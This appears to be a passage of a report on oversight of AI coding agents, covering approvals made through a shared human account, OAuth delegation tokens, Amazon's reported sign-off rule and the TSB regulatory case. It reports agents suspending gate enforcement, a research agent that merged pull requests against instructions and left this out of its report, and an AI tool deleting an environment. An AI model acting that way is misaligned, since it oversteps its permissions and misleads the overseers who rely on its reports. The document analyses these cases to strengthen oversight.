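On 1 October, for example, a merge script read a pull request's overall status instead of the result of the required test. It merged four changes and recorded them as passing, but three had failed the test and the test had not started on the fourth. The company's change log repeated the mistake, so an audit of the log would have found nothing wrong. Manji's check caught all four because it used GitHub's original test records. The script now reads the required test's result directly.

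The check also found six merges outside the protected branches. On 14 October agents had prepared a redesign as eight linked pull requests, each building on the one before. An engineer approved all eight, and an agent then merged seven of them in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so six were merged with approvals given to earlier versions. Their tests began 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all passed.

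Those merges broke no rule, because the company had chosen to protect only the main and production branches. The combined change needed a new approval and a passing test to enter the main branch, and it got both. Combining the pieces first and reviewing the whole afterwards is reasonable. But anyone who reads the history without knowing this will see the technical lead merging six changes on outdated approvals.

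The check needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub to cover all 786 pull requests, so another company could run it every week. Manji has run it once, for the study.

### What the check cannot find

All 71 doubtful approvals pass the check. Each came from an account other than the author's, covered the exact version that merged and arrived in time. The check and the gate both rely on the assumption that a different account means a different person, so a more careful version of the check would not help.

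It also does not show what the required test contained on a given day. At Bashi AI, one job did all the testing until 7 October, when the company split it into several jobs but kept the old name for the combined result. So a record that "test" passed may refer to different checks before and after that date. Manji suggests keeping a dated list of what the required test includes.

An audit that samples approvals would have the same problem. If the auditor picks one of the 71, GitHub will show the lead's name, the version and the time. By 16 October, the changes from 43 of the 71 had reached the live product, so an auditor might test them. Manji expects an auditor to mistake the approvals for the lead's own and plans to disclose in the company's SOC 2 description that agents submitted them.

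### Approvals with a precondition

On 16 October one engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", which was to fix a problem in both that could let a wrong figure pass as valid. GitHub does not support conditional approvals, so it recorded two ordinary ones. Both changes merged through the lead's account before anyone had made the fix. The engineer later proposed the fix for one of them as a separate pull request. The two merges came just after the study's cutoff, so they are not among the 786.

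The engineer had considered the changes and reached a sensible decision, but the gate registered only the approval and not the accompanying comment. An agent that merges whatever the gate allows will also miss the comment, and a busy colleague might too. This error has little to do with who used which account.

Losing this condition mattered because Bashi AI's product reads financial figures. Manji's remedy is to put conditions in a formal request for changes, which blocks the merge until someone resolves it. This can delay a change over a small point, but an engineer who is happy for the fix to come later can approve without conditions and open a separate task. Mirage's gate treats "Conditionally Approve" from its AI reviewer as a refusal, so the reviewer's conditions aren't lost.

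### Agents that could suspend the gate

The company had given the lead's account administrator rights, so an agent using it to pass the gate could also change or remove the gate. Every change to the gate's settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent. During the transition period, agents suspended enforcement for individual merges and restored it immediately afterwards. Most of these changes came under the recorded emergency, so the agents were not rebelling.

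Mirage's rule that the chief technology officer must approve changes to the path list would not have helped Bashi AI, where agents could act as the officer.

Agents also did not always follow written instructions. On 19 August Manji started a research agent with explicit instructions to report its findings and take no action. It merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. It left this out of its report, and the team found out from a routine query.

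After incidents like this one, Manji wrote corrections into files that later agents were supposed to read. Of the 45 standing corrections written between 21 September and 8 October, 35 existed only as text. Software fully enforced 3 and partly enforced the other 7. An AI model helped sort them and nobody repeated the sorting independently, so the exact split is uncertain. Even so, most of these corrections depended on an agent seeing the right file and following it.

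Manji argues that these weaknesses are not new. People shared passwords, ignored written rules and wrote faulty scripts long before coding agents. Agents trigger the same weaknesses far more often, and they do so under an employee's name.

### Separate identities and a decision record

Manji proposes several remedies. Only one was in place during the study.

| Remedy | What it would change | Status at Bashi AI |
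|---|---|---|
| Give each agent role its own account | The log would show which approvals came from agents | Untested |
| Count only approvals from code owners, all of them people | An agent could comment and review, but could not satisfy the gate | Untested |
| Let only people change the gate's settings | An agent could not suspend the rule that restricts it | Untested |
| Record a person's decision through a channel that no agent can use | An agent could not create the evidence of a human decision | Untested |
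| Make merge scripts read the required test on the exact version | A script could not mistake an overall status for a pass | In place |

Separate accounts are not enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. An agent with its own account could still supply the approval that the gate requires. Manji's answer, which matches Anthropic's advice to companies that adopt Claude, is to require approval from human code owners and keep their credentials away from agents.

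The decision record needs the same protection. An agent could record in every approval that the lead had agreed, but that would only be the agent's own claim. Manji's example of better evidence is an approval from an identity that no agent holds. The lead might confirm each approval with a physical security key that the agents' computers cannot access.

This would take Bashi AI some time. The 71 approvals came over ten working days, about seven a day. If Manji had spent ten minutes on each, the work would have taken a little over an hour a day, which seems manageable for a company with three engineers. A company with far more agents might prefer to let an AI reviewer approve routine changes from its own account, as Mirage does, and to say so in its policy. A log that lists an AI as the approver is more useful to an owner than one that lists a person who may never have seen the change.

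Three days after the study ended, agents at Bashi AI were still using the technical lead's account. Manji planned to give them their own identity before the auditor tested the company's controls. According to the study, another software project separated its agent's identity from its maintainer's in October after finding the same problem, but Manji reports no results from that change.

### How a token records who acts for whom

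Identity specialists have a standard way to record that one party is acting for another. OAuth 2.0 is the system behind requests such as "Allow this app to read your calendar?" When the user agrees, the app receives a token, a piece of data it presents instead of the user's password.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines an extension for trading one token for another and distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates a user receives a token that identifies only the user, so the service receiving the token treats the program as that user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token names both of them. Bashi AI's shared login amounted to impersonation with all of the lead's permissions.

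To get a delegation token, the program sends an authorisation server the user's token and one that identifies the program. The server checks both and, if its policy allows the delegation, issues a new token that names both the user and the program. If the program sends only the user's token, it can only get a token that impersonates the user.

Suppose the lead has an agent that coordinates work, and it asks a review agent to approve a pull request. The token that the review agent presents might include:

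```json
{
  "sub": "lead@example.com",
  "scope": "approve-pull-requests",
  "act": {
    "sub": "review-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coordinating-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub", short for subject, is the person on whose behalf the request is made. The outer "act" identifies the current actor, here the review agent, and the "act" nested inside it identifies the previous one. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the deepest one. "Scope" lists what the token permits.

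A record like this would have removed much of the doubt at Bashi AI. The log would have listed each of the 71 approvals as made by the review agent on the lead's behalf, if the platform saved the actor's name as well as the subject's. If it saved only the subject's name, the log would still have shown the lead as the approver.

The standard also has a "may_act" field, which names in advance who is allowed to act for someone, much as an owner names a delegate.

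The standard limits control over a delegation chain in two ways. First, the service that receives a token must base its access decision only on the main fields and the current actor, because earlier actors are "informational only". A company could not use the nested names of earlier actors to block approvals that began with a particular coding agent, though an auditor could read them later. Second, if the owner cancels the original token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires, because the two are not closely tied. An owner who wants to remove a delegate at once needs short-lived tokens or a system that cancels the whole chain.

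### Proposals for AI agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth with three linked tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends. A service that receives all three can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and that this person authorized the action.

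They also argue that instructions in ordinary language are too ambiguous to serve as the only limit on an agent. They propose using software to restrict which files, tools and accounts an agent can reach, so that it cannot do much harm even if it misunderstands its instructions. For example, if the research agent that merged two pull requests had held a token that only allowed it to read the repository, the instruction to take no action would hardly have mattered.

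In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the identity standards body OpenID Foundation, South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend that agents stop impersonating users and act under explicit delegated authority. They warn that it is risky for agents to start further agents, because there is no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each step. A research agent could, for example, start a helper with more permissions than the research needs.

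Standards for such chains are still unfinished. RFC 8693, an internet standard published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), has no standard way to preserve and check the path of delegation across several token exchanges, as an IETF draft (2026) points out. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that existing specifications do not represent delegation relationships consistently. An IETF working group has adopted a broader draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and is continuing it under a new name. The US standards agency NIST is also working on agent identity, and its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is still inviting comments on the page for its project, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

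Bashi AI did not need to wait for any of this. Separate GitHub accounts would already have shown which approvals its agents submitted.

### Permission to approve and a decision about the change

Better identity records would still leave part of Manji's question open. Suppose the lead signs a delegation token on Monday that lets a review agent approve pull requests for a week. On Wednesday an engineer opens a pull request that changes how the product calculates a borrower's debt, and the agent approves it. Every signature is valid and the token names everyone correctly, but the lead cannot have considered the change on Monday because it did not exist yet.

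The token proves that the lead authorized the agent to approve changes. For a routine change, that may be all the company needs from the lead. The company still needs other evidence to determine whether this change was routine and whether the agent reviewed it properly. If company policy required the lead to approve changes to debt calculations personally, the token would be evidence that someone had broken the policy.

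Asking the lead to confirm each approval would produce stronger evidence, because each confirmation would refer to a particular change. It would show that the lead agreed to the change, but not that the lead thought about it. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permissions without reading them because the requests come too often. Chung and Hassan report that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in their data. If an agent can access the lead's signing key, a confirmation does not even prove that the lead agreed.

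The content of a review can be better evidence of thought than the approval itself. One of Bashi AI's engineers ran a new test five times and found that it failed three times, although it had passed in the automatic checks. The author fixed it before the merge. Anyone who doubts that review can repeat the runs. That would show that the change had been examined, but not whether a person or an agent had examined it, since an agent can also run a test and report the result.

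Identity records are more helpful in settling who answers for a failure. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The ruling treated the chatbot as part of the airline's systems and held the company responsible. Bashi AI should probably expect the same if a bad merge exposes a client's documents, whoever or whatever approved it. Inside the company, a shared login leaves Manji answerable for the change either way, whereas a delegation record would show whether Manji had given the agent permission to approve it.

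## Amazon's reported rule that senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes

At Bashi AI, agents approved engineers' changes in a senior person's name. In March 2026, several news outlets reported roughly the opposite arrangement at Amazon, where senior engineers would have to approve any change that a less experienced colleague had made with AI. Amazon denies introducing such a rule. It is still worth examining because many companies will consider one after AI tools cause them problems. It differs from the controls Amazon reportedly did introduce, which applied to particular systems regardless of who had written the change.

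### The outages and the briefing note

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's online store had four high-severity incidents in one week. On Thursday 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account details for about six hours. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported losses at 6.3 million orders for that day and 120,000 orders for an outage on 2 March that showed customers the wrong delivery times.

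The Indian broadcaster NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, says Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, helped trigger the outage on 2 March. Someone caused the larger outage on 5 March by deploying a change to the live store without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

The following Tuesday, Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who runs the store's infrastructure, had asked staff to attend the normally optional meeting. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected many other things. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and acknowledged that safeguards for new uses of generative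 AI were not yet fully established.

The same article attributes the sign-off rule to Treadwell's note. Under the rule, a junior or mid-level engineer who makes a change with AI's help needs approval from someone more senior. The newspaper paraphrased this line instead of quoting it, so there is some doubt about whether Treadwell was announcing a rule, proposing one or describing what some teams already did.

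### What Amazon denies

In a reply published the same week, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread so far. But the tool produced the bad advice, so it was part of the cause, even though a person chose to act on it.

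The reply also called it "false" that Amazon had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports a more specific denial that junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Some coverage nonetheless presents the rule as fact. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, for example, says these engineers "now require" the sign-off.

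The two accounts can both be true. The Financial Times may have reported the note accurately, and Amazon may still have decided against the rule or never meant it to apply across the company. The note was evidently still changing, because the newspaper saw two versions and someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes by the time of the meeting. The rule was probably a line in a briefing document that never took effect as a general requirement, though some teams may have followed it anyway. In the version that Canadian Occupational Safety relays, Amazon denies only that *every* AI-assisted change needs a senior engineer's approval.

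### The 90-day reset

Treadwell's document also announced temporary measures that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the store. They covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, the ones that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments. According to the internal documents, an engineer changing one of these systems had to:

- get two people to review the work
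- use an internal tool to document the change and obtain approval
- pass automated checks based on Amazon's central reliability rules.

Amazon could truthfully say that it had no new rule "for engineers working with AI tools", even though this reset required two reviewers, because the requirement applied to everyone who changed a Tier-1 system, with or without AI.

If the 90 days began that week, they ended in early or mid-June. It is not publicly known whether Amazon then dropped the measures, extended them or made them permanent. Treadwell had promised "more durable solutions", including fixed rules and AI-based safeguards.

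Amazon has publicly confirmed one new human check, mandatory peer review for production access, which it added with other safeguards after a different incident. In December 2025 AWS engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool, make changes to a service that shows customers their costs. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours, the Financial Times reported. Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and says it affected one service in one of 39 regions. Like the reset, the peer review requirement depends on which system someone is about to work on.

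### Who wrote it, and with what tool

The reported rule would have applied when two things were true: the author was not senior, and the author had used AI. Neither says much about what the change could break. Four invented changes show how differently the rule and the reset would work:

| Change | Reported sign-off rule | Reported 90-day reset |
|---|---|---|
| A junior engineer uses AI to correct help text in an internal tool | Senior engineer signs off | Usual review |
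| A junior engineer rewrites payment code by hand | Usual review | Two reviewers |
| A senior engineer has an agent rewrite payment code | Usual review | Two reviewers |
| A junior engineer changes a payment setting by hand, following an AI tool's advice | Depends on whether advice counts as assistance | Two reviewers, if the reset covers settings |

The last row closely resembles the only incident on Amazon's list in which the company admits an AI tool played a part. If "AI-assisted" means that AI wrote some of the code, the rule would have missed that incident. If the term includes asking an AI tool a question, the rule covers nearly everything an engineer does, and no gate can enforce it because a question leaves no trace in the code.

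Even AI-written code is hard to identify afterwards. At Bashi AI, about two-thirds of the agents' pull requests carried no marker of an agent's involvement, so a check for markers would have passed them as human-written. Amazon would therefore have had to rely on engineers to declare their use of AI, and the rule would have penalised those who did by making them wait longer.

The rule probably wouldn't have prevented the 5 March outage either, because whoever made that change skipped an existing approval process, much as an xAI employee did with Grok's prompt. Adding another approver doesn't help if people can deploy without approval.

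Requiring sign-off based on which system a change touches avoids most of these problems, because software can detect the system. Meta's risk score is an alternative, but it needs years of incident records. A list of 335 critical systems needs only people who know which services take orders and payments. Like Mirage's path list, though, it can omit a system that nobody thought critical and that could bring down one that is.

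### The case for a senior engineer

The rule is better justified than the table suggests. Before AI tools, writing a working change to a complicated system required some understanding of that system, which kept most beginners away from the riskiest parts. With these tools, an engineer six months into the job can produce a plausible change to almost anything. Seniority and the use of AI are crude signals, but together they identify the engineers most likely to submit changes they could not have written themselves.

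Experience also helps with the kind of mistake Amazon described. The wiki was out of date, and the engineer's change might not have shown that. Someone who had worked on the system for years might have known that the procedure had changed. Tests rarely catch such errors, because whoever writes them may rely on the same wiki.

A junior engineer also benefits from having a named person to ask, preferably before writing the change. The rule is easy to introduce. A manager can announce it in an email and have it working the next morning, which helps a lot during a run of outages.

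In the delegation chain, the senior engineer would be a delegate and Treadwell the natural owner. The rule as reported doesn't define what the signature means. It could mean that the engineer has read the change and found no fault, accepts the risk, or only knows that the change is happening. After an outage, whoever wrote the change could point to the signature, and the senior engineer could reply that nobody can vouch for 30 changes a day.

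### Queues

A rule like this fails first through lack of time. Suppose one senior engineer signs off for six colleagues, each of whom submits four AI-assisted changes a day, and a proper look at each takes 15 minutes on average. That is six hours of reviewing in an eight-hour day. If requests arrive at random and review times vary in the usual way, the standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts:

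wait = (share of the day in use ÷ share of the day free) × time per review

When the reviewer is busy for 75% of the day, a change waits an average of 3 × 15 = 45 minutes. If the team's output rises by a fifth, to about 29 changes, the reviewer is busy for 90% of the day and the average wait rises to 9 × 15 = 135 minutes. A further 10% rise would fill 99% of the day, and the average wait would eventually exceed 24 working hours. Changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and the same rise here would give this reviewer well over a full day's work each day.

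The senior engineer in this example also does nothing but review, which few companies could afford. Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Several of its engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts left them with more urgent incidents to handle each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. The newsletter Last Week in AWS remarked that the mandatory peer review introduced after the AWS incident requires the people Amazon has been laying off.

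A reviewer with a queue like this can let changes wait or read them faster. Colleagues complain when changes wait, but they usually can't see when a reviewer is reading faster.

### Approval after the hundredth request

Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer and vice-president at Amazon Security, described the second outcome to The Register in June 2026. He said that when people must repeatedly approve agents' actions, "they'll do a good job" at first, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job." He compared this to hospital staff who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually miss a real one. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports on the interview.

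This is one expert's view, and it concerns approving single actions, which come faster than code changes and give the reviewer less to read. But the same mechanism should apply to signing off code changes. If 998 of every 1,000 changes are harmless, as Meta's outage rate suggests, a reviewer can go for weeks without any sign that careful reading is worth the effort.

Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end". Agents at Amazon have their own identities, so the log records that an agent did something on behalf of Eric, which Bashi AI's log could not show. Whoever deploys an agent remains responsible if one of its scripts takes a system down. Limits on what each agent may do replace much of the case-by-case approval. Some destructive actions are off limits to every agent, and each agent has a maximum set of permissions, with a narrower set for each task. Brandwine accepts that none of this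 is foolproof. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database may look for another way to do it, and Brandwine says explaining the reason for the ban works much better.

Under Brandwine's version, a junior engineer who deploys an agent is responsible for the result. The reported rule would have moved some of that responsibility to a senior colleague who spent a few minutes looking at the change. Brandwine's version gives the author a stronger reason to be careful, but it doesn't help an author who doesn't know enough to see the danger.

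Amazon's later guidance to its engineers also emphasises results. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) published an internal memo stating that any definition of good AI-assisted practice would look antiquated within a year. The memo favours judging engineers by long-term outcomes and calls counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" as measures, a criticism that would also apply to counts of sign-offs.

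### What developers report about their own reviewing

The best recent evidence on whether reviewers can cope is *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, conducted in August and September 2026. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. More than half had difficulty reviewing large changes, and about half had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Half also said they sometimes approve agent-written code they do not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

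These are opinions and recollections that nobody checked against actual reviews. The sample also isn't representative. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, then discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast. The survey is largely about developers supervising their own agents. A senior engineer reading a colleague's change has less context but is also less attached to it, and the 69% figure doesn't show which difference matters more.

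Another of the survey's results is more relevant to Amazon's incident. Agents ask permission while they work to do things like run a command or open a sensitive file, and these actions may leave no trace in the finished code. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A senior engineer who signs off the finished code would not see these approvals.

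Knowing about the danger did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a reason to doubt that an email about recent outages will make approvals more careful.

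Developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that the lines give people something concrete to check. If so, a sign-off request should include the systems affected, the test results, how to undo the change and the source of any advice the author followed. Naming the source might have exposed the outdated wiki.

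### How often agents' changes merge without review

When nobody requires a sign-off, agents' changes to public repositories are often merged without a second person's input. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied 26,999 merged pull requests from two datasets of fairly popular open-source projects. In the larger dataset, 79% of agents' merged pull requests were silent, meaning that nobody other than the author had commented on or reviewed them. In the smaller one, 49% were silent.

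The larger figure mostly reflects one product, OpenAI's Codex, which opened 16,935 of the 21,855 pull requests in that dataset and accounted for 90% of the silent merges. This implies that about 92% of Codex's merged pull requests had no outside review, compared with about 35% for the other agents combined. Codex may have been popular with people who work alone and have no colleague to review their changes.

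The comparison is fairer among contributors who have no formal association with the project, because they cannot merge their own work. In the smaller dataset, other people reviewed 83% of their pull requests when a person had written them and 64% when an agent had. The gap remained after Soualhi and Suleiman adjusted for size, tests and the project's popularity. This is surprising, since an unknown agent's work would seem to need at least as much checking as an unknown person's.

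People did not reliably review riskier changes more often either. When an agent changed both the application and the infrastructure that builds or runs it, the review rate rose from 47.5% to 53.1% in one dataset and fell from 52.5% to 36.2% in the other. The fall rests on only 80 matched pairs and could be due to chance. Between 43% and 56% of these mixed changes merged silently, typically in about half an hour. Some had altered the automatic tests that were supposed to check them, so passing those tests meant very little. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring human approval for changes to infrastructure files, which again bases the check on what a change touches.

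A pull request merged without comment counts as silent even if a maintainer or developer checked it carefully first. The pull requests also date from June and July 2025, when agents were much weaker, and the study excludes everything that maintainers rejected. Amazon has dedicated reliability teams and gradual releases, which most open-source projects lack. The study is decent evidence that review of agents' work becomes patchy when it is left to habit, but it doesn't show how much harm resulted.

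### Older evidence on outside approval

Long before coding agents, the research programme DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) surveyed software teams about how they approve changes. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) presents the early results, based on about 23,000 survey responses. Teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, released less often, took longer to deliver a change and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. DORA's 2019 report added that organisations with heavyweight approval processes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

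These results are correlations between survey answers, so they don't prove that outside approval doesn't work, though they are often quoted as proof. A company whose systems keep breaking may add approvals in response, and the data would then show a slow company with many approvals and no better failure rate. The teams were also made up of people reviewing code that colleagues had written at human speed.

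The findings also apply only partly to Amazon's reported rule. DORA objected to approvers outside the team and recommended peer review instead. A senior engineer who sits with the team and knows the system is close to a peer, but one who signs off for several teams and has never worked on their code is close to the outside approvers in the surveys. A company that adopts senior sign-off should therefore care at least as much about whether the approver knows the system as about their seniority.

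### Whether agents should do the reviewing

If people can't keep up with reviewing changes, perhaps agents should do it instead. Martin Monperrus, a professor of software engineering, argues that inspection by agents will replace human review, and the evidence above gives this view some support. An AI reviewer reads the two-hundredth change of the day as closely as the first, and a company can run more copies of it when the queue grows. Some AI reviewers also find bugs that people miss, as Anthropic's did with the caching bug in Claude Code. AI reviewers should also be compared with human reviewers as they actually work, when they are tired, have 20 requests waiting and sometimes approve code without understanding it.

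Amazon's outdated wiki suggests the best reason to have a senior engineer, rather than a second AI agent, review a change. An AI tool read the page and gave an engineer bad advice. A second agent reviewing the resulting change might well consult the same page and confirm that the engineer had followed the correct procedure. Adding more copies of that agent would not help, since they would all rely on the same page. A person who remembered the procedure changing could catch the error, even though the company never recorded the change.

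A defender of agent inspection could argue that the company should correct the wiki and let the agent examine the live system. Amazon did update its internal guidance. That removes one known error, and over time it may well reduce the number of cases where people have an advantage. The engineer in the incident was a person and did not notice the mistake, so the incident is a reason to keep a reviewer who knows the system, but it offers little support for human reviewers in general. Correcting the wiki also doesn't settle who is accountable for a bad change, and an agent cannot be, however well it reads.

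At Anthropic, people manually review changes to the critical parts of Claude Code, and automated review handles the outer layers. This focuses reviewers' limited attention where a mistake would do the most damage, regardless of how senior the person who wrote the change is or which tools they used. Amazon's reset similarly focused on 335 core systems, but it added reviewers for those systems and left review of the rest unchanged.

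Deciding what belongs in the core is difficult. Anthropic had to withdraw its instruction about message length, even though it hardly looked critical. An owner who copies the split has to include the agent's prompt, permissions and tests in the core, along with the obviously important code. The owner also has to move the boundary when an incident shows that it was wrong.

The people who review the core also need to stay good at it. Wu and colleagues cite psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the less often an automated system fails, the less practice people get at catching the remaining failures. Engineers who learned to review by reading hundreds of minor changes may be excellent at judging critical ones, but their successors will have read far fewer unless the company deliberately sends them some routine changes to review.

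## What UK financial rules ask of a senior manager who delegates

UK banks have less freedom than Amazon to decide who answers for a bad change. Under the Senior Managers Regime, in force since March 2016, a bank must name the senior person responsible for each part of its business, and regulators can fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps to run it properly. Senior managers may delegate, but they remain responsible for choosing the delegate and overseeing the work. The regime therefore offers a legal test for an owner who lets an AI reviewer approve routine changes.

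The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) enforce it. The PRA focuses on whether banks are safe and sound, and the FCA focuses on how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

### Named responsibilities and conduct rules

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities listing what they answer for. The bank also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that executives cannot easily blame one another after a failure. An AI tool can still fall within several people's responsibilities. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a senior manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to whoever runs IT or risk management, and that each manager may have to answer for the use of AI in their own business area.

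Three of the regime's conduct rules matter most for delegation. Each requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure something:

- Rule 1: the business they are responsible for "is controlled effectively".
- Rule 2: that business "complies with the relevant requirements and standards of the regulatory system".
- Rule 3: any delegation of their responsibilities is "to an appropriate person", and they "oversee the discharge of the delegated responsibility effectively".

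The FCA's handbook gives examples of poor delegation. One is delegating a matter without reasonable grounds for believing that the delegate has the competence, knowledge or seniority to deal with it. Others are forgetting about the matter afterwards, failing to ask for adequate reports, and accepting an implausible explanation without testing it.

### Who has to prove what

To act against a senior manager over a breach by the firm, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity in which that happened, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

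Parliament originally planned to make senior managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped this requirement before it took effect. The regulator can also accuse a manager of breaking a conduct rule, and again it has to show that the manager's own conduct fell short.

A manager with no records is not automatically guilty. But the regulator can prove its case much more easily if it has emails showing the manager was warned and the manager has nothing to show how they responded.

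### TSB's failed migration

In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB. The case concerned TSB's outsourcing of a very large IT project. It did not involve AI or routine changes, but it shows in detail how a regulator judges a manager who relied on other people's assurances.

TSB had been renting its IT systems from its former owner, Lloyds Banking Group. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, it planned to move TSB's customers to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Two Sabadell subsidiaries, together called SABIS, would design, build, test and run the platform. They relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with those suppliers for this work.

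According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also listed him as owner of the risk that the migration would make its systems unstable and harm customers. TSB's responsibilities map made each executive accountable for their part of the migration, even if they delegated it to someone who reported to them.

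TSB moved most of its services to a new platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and so did the technology in branches. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it fully. Going back to the old platform was practically impossible.

### The assurance Abarca relied on

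Before the migration, Abarca asked SABIS for assurance that the platform would perform as agreed. SABIS replied by letter on 5 April, reporting some test results and saying it felt "comfortable" that the few remaining tests would reveal no cause for concern. It also said that three of its four most critical suppliers had confirmed in writing that they were ready. SABIS had asked for those confirmations only the day before. The fourth arrived on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option.

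SABIS did not send TSB the suppliers' confirmations at the time, and all but one included caveats about unfinished tests or tasks. Abarca knew work was outstanding, but he did not ask for further formal confirmation once it was supposed to be complete, or check whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it.

On 17 April Abarca signed a statement for the board. In one paragraph he wrote that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it would meet its obligations, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board papers included a 972-page memorandum recommending the migration, but not SABIS's letter of confirmation. The board therefore relied on Abarca, Abarca relied on SABIS, and SABIS relied on its suppliers.

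TSB had already moved a few services, such as its mobile app and cash machines, and had problems with each. An October 2017 report that Abarca helped to write found that testing had missed some of the defects that caused these problems and that recovery had been too slow in some cases. The same month, the board learned from a risk report that TSB still could not understand its full exposure to SABIS and its suppliers. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the rest of the migration.

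The PRA found that Abarca broke Rule 2 by not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS as the outsourcing rules required. It concluded that he was "over-reliant" on SABIS's letter. It also rejected the argument that it was enough for the suppliers' contracts to comply with the rules, because TSB's actual oversight had to meet the standard set in those contracts.

The PRA set the penalty at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000. A 30% discount for settling early reduced it to £81,620. The PRA did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

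### Which parts of the reasoning carry over

The PRA expected care that matched the risk of a complex, large-scale programme. An edit to an agent's prompt is usually small and easy to reverse, so an owner could reasonably check it far less thoroughly. The PRA also decided the case under Rule 2 and the outsourcing rules, not under Rule 3 on delegation. Its objections to the assurance are still relevant because an owner who uses an AI reviewer can easily end up with the same kind of assurance.

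| Assurance at TSB | What was wrong with it | Equivalent for an AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| SABIS expected the remaining tests to go well | It was partly a forecast, and nobody obtained an updated letter | The supplier expects its new model to review at least as well as the old one |
| The suppliers had told SABIS they were ready | Most had added caveats, and Abarca did not check how SABIS had assessed them | A team lead reports that the reviewer "is working well", without listing what it approved |
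| The suppliers had suitable contracts | A contract does not show that anyone supervised the work | The supplier has a SOC 2 report and a contract that promises quality |
| TSB had chosen SABIS for the job | TSB did not formally reassess it after the early problems | The company tested the reviewer once, before two model updates and several bad approvals |

In every row the owner has a document that may well be honest, but none of the documents gives the owner current evidence about the delegated work. Having more documents doesn't help much either. TSB had more than 40 reports from outside consultants and a data room of evidence for its readiness checks.

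The last row is probably the most useful for owners of AI agents, because a model update can make both an AI reviewer's test results and the record of a Meta runbook out of date.

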